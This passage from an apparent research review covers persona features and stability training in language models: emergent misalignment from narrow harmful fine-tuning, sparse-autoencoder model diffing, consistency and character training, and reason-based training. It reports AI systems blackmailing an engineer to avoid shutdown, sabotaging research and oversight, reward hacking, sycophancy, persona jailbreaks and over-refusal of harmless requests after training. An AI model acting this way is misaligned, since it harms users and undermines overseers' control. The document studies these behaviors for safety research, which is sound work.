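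Che and Wu studied only finished models. To compare priorities before and after training, a researcher would fit the axis on the earlier checkpoint, apply it to both models on the same requests, and then refit it on the trained model to check for rotation. Sparse data could make this comparison misleading. When Che and Wu predicted the honesty–privacy direction in Qwen2.5-14B from ten other pairs, only one of which involved privacy, the prediction had the wrong sign in 88% of resampled datasets. An apparent reversal of priorities after training could therefore come from the choice of conflicts, and ruling that out would require several conflicts for each value.

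## Finding persona features and checking whether retraining removes them

A persona vector covers only a trait that a researcher has thought to describe. To find unanticipated changes, researchers need to search many candidate features at once. The best-known method for this comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data causes broad misbehavior. Researchers can induce this misbehavior and then train it away, so it is useful for testing whether retraining removes a disposition or only its expression.

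Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code had little of this effect when the prompts presented it as material for a security course, so the apparent intent mattered more than the code. The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the test questions, and Nadaf notes that it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

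In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and every dataset made it broadly misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about equally misaligned. Safety training did seem to help in reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

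### Model diffing step by step

Model diffing means looking for interpretable differences between a model before and after training. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle-layer activations of GPT-4o's base model, recorded on pretraining text. They then applied it to the model before and after harmful fine-tuning.

1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers and recorded how active each feature was, averaged over the tokens of the conversations.
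2. They subtracted the earlier average from the later one and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the 40 that made it most misaligned.
4. For each of the 40, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They also steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the misbehavior went away. Ten features remained.
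5. They read the documents that activated each of the ten most strongly and named it accordingly.

In symbols, if $\bar f_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$, the ranking in step 2 uses

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}}.$$

Steering is essential because the feature that increases most may not be the one that helps explain the misalignment. Suppose one feature rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 1.0 to 1.9. The second increases more, but if steering with it only makes the model write longer lists, while steering with the first makes the model recommend fraud, then only the first helps explain the misalignment.

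Because the autoencoder comes from the base model, it is biased toward finding that fine-tuning reuses existing features, a bias Marks and colleagues acknowledge. A representation built from scratch in fine-tuning would appear as a mixture of old features or be lost in the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues chose this design because they expected the relevant representations to form in pretraining, and they think it worked partly because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which learn features from several models jointly. The same caution applies to stability training, since commercial post-training can use many more than a few thousand examples.

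### The toxic persona feature

The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was number 10 in the ranking, and Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it responds mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to adopt a different persona. Its peak activity separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the voice of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

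Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The features affect different behaviors. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior of any of the fine-tuned models, so "the misaligned persona" is probably a mixture of features.

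Wang and colleagues investigated why narrow training would activate such a feature by adding it to the original model and measuring how well the model then predicted the training answers. The model's prediction error fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce this error quickly by strengthening a feature the model already has. This fits the persona selection model, in which training favors the characters that would have given the training responses.

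Across the fine-tuned models in the main experiments, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also became more active before behavior changed. In models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero by 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but did worse on tests of deception and sabotage of oversight.

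These results are promising for auditing, but Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehavior they were looking for. They reduced this advantage by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature then ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of the top 100 features might have noticed them, but testing them by steering would still require a behavior to measure.

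Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written answers made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and sometimes misaligned, yet the toxic persona feature was barely active, so a monitor built on this feature alone would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect. An unchanged toxic persona feature after stability training would therefore not rule out other kinds of damage.

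### What remains after realignment

Wang and colleagues then further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, this time on good data. After 35 steps with four examples each, training on secure code had reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a single ambiguous answer accounted for that remainder. Training on correct health advice, a different field from the original training, reduced it to 0.5%. They call this emergent realignment.

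Recovery was slower on a broader set of misbehaviors. All the scores fell, but some had not returned to their starting levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that retraining in a different field mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehavior, while retraining in the same field comes closer to reversing the training that caused it.

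They also tracked the features that had caused misalignment as the models recovered. Activity in these features fell along with the misalignment score. After retraining on health advice, however, the toxic persona feature remained above its original level even though the score was almost zero, so the model's answers had recovered more fully than its internal state.

It is harder to say what the remaining activity does. The model still wrote more insecure code, so part of the old disposition was visible when it was asked for code. Wang and colleagues do not report steering the recovered models or removing the remaining activity, either of which would show whether it still affects answers. They also do not report comparing all the features of a recovered model with those of the original, so they could have missed a new suppressing mechanism added by retraining. They do not report a second round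 of harmful training either, although Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that misalignment would return quickly. Misalignment can also persist but appear only in response to cues that standard test prompts lack.

The model recovered after about 140 examples. That is very few for teaching a model a good character, but it could be enough to bring back one it already has. This is also a reason not to rely on light retraining, because a model that returns to the assistant persona this easily may also be easy to move away from it.

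### The same search in four open models

The GPT-4o results come from a single closed model, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful answers in medicine, law or security, which made 17% to 35% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They compared each model with a copy trained on correct answers in the same field, which cancels out changes that any training in that field would cause. A study of stability training needs a similar harmless control.

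Between 7% and 27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. These percentages may mostly reflect how many features the 44 test prompts activate, so they may not mean that training changed the model only slightly. A feature that never activates on those prompts cannot change on them, and almost any feature that does activate will have a slightly different average after training. The largest changes are more informative. Most were in features that had no obvious link to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy, crisis support and the model's identity as an assistant weakened.

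Vetter and colleagues then picked about 30 candidates per model by reading their descriptions and steered the aligned models with them.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering (%) | Highest rate from harmful fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
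| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3 | 26.7 |

The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to talk the assistant into an "evil" mode and closely resembles the toxic persona feature. Randomly chosen features from the same lists of the 200 largest increases almost never caused misalignment. But the size of a feature's change did not predict how much misalignment it caused under steering, and the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at curing it. A sharp rise in a persona feature after stability training is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the feature keeps the model steady.

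The weakened features matter more for stability. Strengthening one that tracks the model's claims to be an assistant cut misalignment in the medically trained Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Qwen, strengthening a feature for safety warnings cut misalignment from 20.7% to 2.5%. Protective training might strengthen such features, but steering shows only that they can restore good answers, and no one in this study trained a model to use them. Steering also left the misaligned models as incoherent as before, so it did not undo all the effects of harmful training.

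Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found villains from fan pages, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political blogs. When they trained each model on the 1,000 top documents for one of its features, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. Yet training on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into question-and-answer pairs. When another model used the documents as seeds for new question-and-answer pairs, training on those pairs produced misalignment in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers. The researchers suggest that harmful training attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. Training on text about villains would then make a model better at portraying them without making its assistant act like one. The same distinction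 applies to good personas, since a model can represent a cautious character more strongly without its assistant becoming more cautious.

### A persona subspace that precedes training

The evidence so far comes from persona features found in a model that harmful training had already changed. Nadaf instead extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Removing this subspace from the activations during harmful training cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, as the previous section described. Adding it to the untouched model at increasing strengths raised the misalignment rate from 0.0% through 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect at any strength.

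To test whether the subspace captures writing style, Nadaf extracted a second set of directions for style and a third for topic, using equally varied prompts. About 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style directions and about 90% outside the topic directions. Removing the subspace might simply damage the assistant, because the subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the default assistant character (a cosine of 0.565). Nadaf therefore made the subspace perpendicular to that direction and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

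**Activations and weights.** Nadaf also removed the subspace from the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, so that the weights that write to the residual stream could not change along it. This had no effect on misalignment, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The model learned the narrow bad advice nearly as well as before. Other weight changes evidently still moved the activations along the persona directions. The two interventions trained different sets of weights, but each had its own control. A researcher who looked only at weight changes along a persona direction could wrongly conclude that training had left the persona alone, so comparisons of a stability-trained model with its predecessor should rely on activations.

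**The first step of training.** Nadaf next asked how early harmful data begins to push a model toward misalignment. The first update on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more than the first update on the same code with an educational framing. This held for 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two updates shared. The cosine between the first update and the direction that raises misalignment was slightly larger for ordinary chat data (0.0233) than for insecure code (0.0192). Much of the early movement is therefore common to fine-tuning in general.

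**Dependence on the training method.** Whether training uses an existing persona can depend on how it changes the weights. Drake and Eberstadt, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on the same insecure code with each method, LoRA made 3.4% of its answers misaligned and moved it toward the persona direction, while full fine-tuning made 0.3% misaligned and moved it slightly away. Full fine-tuning on overtly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for fitting the data, and that a method with enough capacity doesn't need it if the data are far from the persona.

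If this carries over to protective data, the same stability examples could strengthen a steady persona under LoRA but teach a narrow rule under full fine-tuning. The rates are low and all come from one model family, so this possibility still needs testing. But a result about stability training with LoRA may not apply to a commercial model trained in another way.

Drake and Eberstadt also find that fine-tuning can make a model worse in two ways, by moving it back toward the unaligned base model or by activating a specific bad persona. In their models, these two directions were nearly perpendicular. The drift toward the base model was large but also occurred without emergent misalignment, while movement along the persona direction occurred only with it. A relapse after stability training could follow either path, so it makes sense to measure both. They also report that steering away from the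 persona during training increased misalignment across three seeds. Nadaf described this result as resting on a single seed.

### Do the personas themselves degrade?

In all of this work, harmful training selects from a set of personas that otherwise stays intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the set itself, leaving the model less able to tell characters apart or play any of them consistently. They call this persona-model collapse. They do not claim that it replaces reweighting, and both could happen in the same model.

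They first fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, or on secure code as a control. Each model then role-played 100 characters and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each one, ten times per item. After insecure-code training, more answers fell at the ends of the 0–5 scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training, but also by 60% after secure-code training, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the loss.

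A personality questionnaire gave the same pattern for GPT-4o. General knowledge did not detectably decline in any of the four model families. GPT-4o also still answered a simple lookup task in the same format perfectly, so it had not just lost the ability to use a rating scale.

The internal evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente gave it 1,000 instructions to play a character and recorded its activation at the end of each. They measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy, using the participation ratio

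$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If four directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 256/64, or 4. If one has a variance of 13 and the others 1 each, the total is the same but the ratio is 256/172, or about 1.5. Moving every character by the same amount toward a dark persona would not change the ratio, so a drop would mean that something other than a uniform shift had occurred.

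The ratio dropped, but the drop was clear only in the final layers. At the last layer, it was 10.5% lower than before training, a decrease about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, its decrease exceeded the control's by only half a percentage point.

This is limited support for collapse. The last layer prepares the next token, so a narrower range there could mean that the model has fewer ways of starting its reply, while the characters remain distinct in earlier layers. A shift toward a dark persona that affects some characters more than others could also lower the ratio. Each condition had one training run, and training on secure code, the control, lowered the coherence of Qwen3's ordinary answers from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100. The behavioral evidence is broader, although some of it also appeared after harmless training.

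In related work, Nadaf found that preventing harmful training from changing a small set of weight directions associated with misalignment reduced the model's tendency toward misaligned answers, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052 with groups of prompts as the unit of analysis). The same constraint also reduced the model's preference for fitting replies when a prompt asked it to portray a capable bad character, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. A random constraint left the preference at 9.56. Protecting a model in this way can therefore narrow the range of characters it can play.

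Stability training could have the same side effect. A model might hold its position against every pushy user because it has become worse at representing anyone who would give in. It would pass pressure tests, and its lower projection on the sycophancy vector would look like reweighting. Applying the questionnaire and the participation ratio to the stability-trained model, its predecessor and a harmless control could distinguish this loss from reweighting. The loss would matter to developers because users also ask models to write fiction, argue the other side and explain how a manipulator thinks.

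### A claimed safety persona

Nearly all of this evidence comes from making models worse. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a good persona in models that process images as well as text. These models are often easier to attack than text-only ones because an attacker can hide a harmful request in a picture.

Their method takes its name from Turner's 2025 idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on many descriptions of dangerous AI starts to behave that way. Yang and colleagues hoped for the opposite effect. They had GPT-4o-mini turn summaries of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, such as surveillance rooms with warning signs, and generated 700 images from them. They then fine-tuned each model on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the images, such as "What does this image show?" The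 training data contain no refusals or safety labels. They report that the fine-tuned models resisted more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and kept their general abilities.

Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that the models internalized vigilance and caution. They define a safety-oriented persona as a set of internal features, the opposite of the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found, so their claim is about representations. But the evaluation criteria they set out are attack success rate, answer quality and the rate of unnecessary refusals, all of which another model judges from outputs. Better scores on these could come from a new persona, but also from a change in how the models read images, or from a habit of describing a picture instead of obeying text inside it. The last explanation seems quite plausible, because some of the attacks place harmful instructions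 in the image, and the training consists of thousands of examples of describing images.

The hypothesis also does not clearly predict the direction of the effect. If models conform to what their training data depict, pictures of menacing AI should make them more menacing. Yang and colleagues note that images of weapons or danger can activate threat-related persona features. They expect models to become more vigilant instead because the images carry warnings, but they could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

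Yang and colleagues argue that any improvement must come from the images, since the text contains no safety instruction. This does not follow, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and training on a safety-trained model's text may pass on some of that model's way of responding. A fair comparison would use cheerful or neutral images, with the same questions and the same model writing the answers. Yang and colleagues also chose GPT-4o-mini over three stronger models because it gave the largest safety effect. If they made that choice on the same benchmarks they report, the reported effect is probably somewhat inflated.

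Model diffing could test the persona claim directly. The experiment looks feasible because one of the trained models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, which Vetter and colleagues studied with public autoencoders. However, the autoencoder would first have to reconstruct the vision model's activations well. A researcher would compare the trained model with a copy trained on neutral images, using harmful requests in plain text to rule out effects of image reading. If training produced a safety persona, features for refusal, caution or assistant identity should be more active, and steering them back down should let attacks succeed again. If the toxic persona feature had become more active instead, the vigilance explanation would probably be wrong, regardless of the attack scores.

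## Comparing stability-training methods by what they change inside the model

Developers have tried to make models steadier by training their answers, their activations, the character they present and the reasons they give. Published work on consistency training includes a few measurements of what changes inside the model, but the evidence for the other methods is almost entirely behavioral.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

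Irpan and colleagues compared two forms of consistency training. Both aim to make a model treat a wrapped prompt, which adds a misleading opinion or a jailbreak, as it would the clean prompt. Output consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, does this with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to clean prompts.

Activation consistency training uses no answers at all. Its loss compares activations in the residual stream:

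$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\ell}\;\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ under the current weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The clean activations are a fixed target, so training can lower the loss only by changing how the model processes the wrapped prompt.

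The mean covers every layer but only the tokens in the shared suffix, the longest run of tokens with which both prompts end. Irpan and colleagues matched only these tokens because training was unstable when they matched all positions. If the wrapper puts "I like answer A" in front of a multiple-choice question, the shared suffix is the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the suffix can shrink to the single token that marks the end of the prompt, and the loss then constrains very little.

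The method grew out of the patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, in which copying in all the clean activations raised the rate of avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Full patching simulates a model with zero loss on every prompt token. Training reached 64%, or about two fifths of the possible gain. Part of the shortfall must come from the suffix restriction, since patching also covered the wrapper's tokens. Training only the second half of the layers gave a rate of 60%, so sycophancy does not seem to arise only in late layers.

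The table compares the two methods on sycophancy and on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests to which the researchers added jailbreaks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided, before | After output training | After activation training | Jailbreaks that succeeded, before | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
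| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in the Gemma models. In Gemini, the gain from activation training was within the margin of error. Preference training made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering its score for avoiding sycophancy from 86% to 73%, although it had stopped more attacks than supervised training in Nguyen and colleagues' refusal experiments.

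Output training protected every model against jailbreaks much better than activation training did, but it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On 105 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, Gemini answered 98% before training, 95% after activation training and 73% after output training. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they selected the final model, since some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

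Irpan and colleagues also tracked the output and activation losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Output training moved the activations on wrapped and clean prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Activation training brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the output loss. The two models avoided sycophancy about equally often (74.0% and 73.3%), so similar scores can come from different internal changes.

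One possible explanation is that the output-trained model still represents the user's opinion, perhaps more strongly than before, but has learned to answer correctly anyway. The activation-trained model may be less influenced by the opinion when it processes the question. Total distance cannot confirm this because it does not show which directions changed. The comparison covers only sycophancy in one small model, so it does not explain why activation training did worse on jailbreaks.

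**Why the activation constraint fell short.** Irpan and colleagues expected activation training either to be too difficult or to clearly beat output training, because it constrains the computation more directly. Neither happened. A toy example shows how a model can satisfy most of the constraint without behaving better. Suppose the activations on the wrapped and clean prompts differ by (10, 2), and only the second number affects whether the model complies with a harmful request. If training shrinks the difference to (1, 2), the squared distance falls from 104 to 5, a 95% reduction, but the model complies exactly as before.

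The activation loss also applies only to the prompt. The model can still draw on the wrapper's text while it writes its answer, which may be one reason the fully patched model failed 14% of the time. The activation loss also had a weight of only 0.0001. Combining both methods in Gemini gave about the same result as output training alone (6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 5.7%), possibly because the output loss dominated. This result therefore doesn't show whether an activation constraint could add anything to output training.

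The two methods may also lead models to refuse differently. In one transcript, a jailbreak asked Gemini to play a boastful genius who never declines a question, then requested instructions for making a drug precursor. The output-trained model refused in the usual formal voice, while the activation-trained model played the character but gave no instructions. If this pattern is common, a jailbreak can change a model's persona without making it comply, and a monitor that watched only the persona would raise a false alarm. Irpan and colleagues report that activation training produced more such evasions, but they did not count them.

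### What consistency training makes consistent

Consistency training relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. Suppose a model's average projection on the sycophancy vector is 2 on clean prompts and 6 on pushy ones. Matching the activations would lower the 6 to 2. In a model that flatters everyone, the projections might be 6 and 7, and the same training would lower the 7 to 6. The activation loss would then be close to zero, but the model would be sycophantic on both kinds of prompt. Irpan and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their jailbreak data by keeping only cases where the model refused the clean request.

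In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To induce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers.

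The table shows the results for output and activation training. Each pair of figures is based on 20 runs. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative change means less misbehavior.

| Misbehavior | Output training: runs that improved | Mean change | Activation training: runs that improved | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% | −48.5 | 100% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 |
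| Reliance on a spurious cue | 70% | −13.2 | 30% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 35% | +10.0 | 10% | +18.8 |

Consistency training strengthened sycophancy, most clearly in the activation-trained models, and sharply reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, so it did not simply preserve the models' existing dispositions. The results for the spurious cue, and for output training on sycophancy, could be due to chance.

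Africa and Mani suggest that the effect depends on how coherent the misbehavior is. Sycophancy is a single habit of agreeing and praising, whereas reward hacking is a collection of unrelated tricks, which training for agreement between answers would tend to average away. As evidence, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same prompts, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But comparing two models gives only indirect evidence of how stable one model's behavior is when its prompt changes.

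The results also depend on the model's starting behavior and prior post-training. Africa and Mani note that Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, which usually answer clean questions honestly. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that started from the base version and barely changed it (−0.2 points) in those that started from the instruction-tuned version.

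**Selecting among a model's own answers.** In five of the seven methods, the model produces its own training labels, for example by writing three answers and keeping the one it assigns the highest probability. Whether this makes the model worse depends on whether bad answers tend to score higher than good ones. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the model keeps one whenever at least one of the three is sycophantic, which happens with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. If they always score lower, it keeps one only when all three are sycophantic, which happens with probability $0.4^3$, or 6%.

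In most of the experiments, the score was nearly unrelated to misbehavior, so selection should have had little effect, but behavior still changed. Africa and Mani then ran a control that trained models on a single answer per prompt, with no selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, so much of that improvement may come from training on any self-generated text. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control (−0.7 points), and they conclude that selection strengthens sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with scores that barely track misbehavior, and they leave the full causal explanation open. Any study of stability training that uses a model's own answers would need the same control.

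Consistency training also increased compliance with harmful requests, a side effect that the four tests of misbehavior would have missed. The average compliance score on StrongREJECT rose from 0.003 to 0.113, which is still low, but the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

All of these outcomes are measures of output, even for the method that trains activations. Measuring each model's projection on the sycophancy vector for clean prompts before any consistency training might show which models the training will make worse.

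### Training a character

Outside researchers could hardly study character training until Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a full implementation in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. These include sarcastic, poetic and sycophantic characters, and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The "flourishing" character tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

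In the first stage of training, distillation, a stronger model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then makes the in-character answers more probable. In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these texts is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. Maiya and colleagues applied the procedure to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

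**Asking the model to drop the persona.** They reasoned that a character learned in depth should replace the model's sense of how the assistant behaves when it is not playing a role. To test this, they added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, for instance telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then read each answer and guessed which of the 11 characters had written it. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of answers assigned to a character that really came from it) and recall $R$ (the share of a character's answers that the classifier found):

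$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the classifier labels 50 answers as poetic, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 20 poetic answers. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. When a model drops its character for the ordinary assistant voice, its answers no longer have the style the classifier detects, so F1 falls.

Characters set up by a system prompt often collapsed under these instructions. Activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average score, and distillation with introspection did better than distillation alone. Like activation capping, which limits how far activations can drift, steering acts only while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Steering also distorted the writing. A language model judge rated the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons,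 depending on the model.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more," and the trained model wrote the next reply. The trained model's context therefore contained an ordinary assistant reply that appeared to be its own. The table gives the F1 scores for the trained model's reply.

| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
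| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues describe the result as a deep change in the assistant's persona, but their evidence is behavioral. The classifier takes only text as input, and they report no measurements of the models' activations. The tests show that the character became the model's default manner, but they are weaker evidence that the model's dispositions changed beyond that.

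The introspection stage trains the model to describe the character as its own identity. When a user then asks for the model's real self, the trained character is the natural reply, so the model may be following the instruction rather than resisting it. A model with only a system prompt, by contrast, is told to play a part and then told to stop. Comparing the two may therefore measure what each model treats as its identity more than how well it withstands pressure.

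The classifier also detects style more readily than values, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that character training changes the manner of a response more than its content. The test can show that a sarcastic model stays sarcastic, but not whether the flourishing model would tell a hard truth to a user who plainly wants to hear something else.

Another measure comes closer to capturing preferences. The model receives two trait words, silently chooses one and answers in that manner, and a judge guesses which it chose. Repeating this 25,000 times ranks about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three learned the "loving" character, so training moved the models toward one profile. Even in this test, the model gives up nothing by choosing one manner over another.

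Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are well beyond the standard error of 1.2 points, although Maiya and colleagues say that only the malicious character clearly lowered scores on the general benchmarks. The other two models did not show a clear decline for both characters. Qwen had been trained to be candid, and a classifier trained to recognize the candid character would not have detected its loss of accuracy.

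### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examined values more directly, using scenarios in which an AI system can reach its goal by unethical means. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Two others involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across these three scenarios.

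The Anthropic researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant turned down the temptation in both datasets, but in the second it also explained its values. The best version of the second dataset lowered the rate to about 3%. The pattern held when every dataset had the same number of transcripts.

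In an even more effective dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice on a situation where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the original scenarios. The result also depended on the quality of the answers. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

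Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits, as the surface account predicts. Training on the advice data, which contained only chat, improved the model's behavior both when it acted on its own with tools and on a broader audit. A rule tied to the training prompts could not explain that transfer.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves cause the effect. Answers that explain the values behind them also differ in tone, length and care from answers that don't. A fairer test would compare them with equally polished answers that explain something else, such as the practical details of the case. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings.

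Two other observations bear on the reweighting account. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when researchers changed the AI's name in the sabotage scenario from Claude to something else. Later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what they think and what Claude thinks. Both results would make sense if safety training had attached good behavior to a particular character, which the model does not always treat as itself. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's activations across versions of the sabotage scenario that differ only in the name. The reweighting account would have direct support if changing the name moved the activations away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis and steering them back restored good behavior.

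Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AI characters in general. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny found that documents could add a new association more easily than they could override an old one, which raises the question of whether these stories weakened the model's existing picture of a dangerous AI or added a second picture beside it. Behavior in the tested scenarios cannot show which happened.

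### Training on beneficial traits

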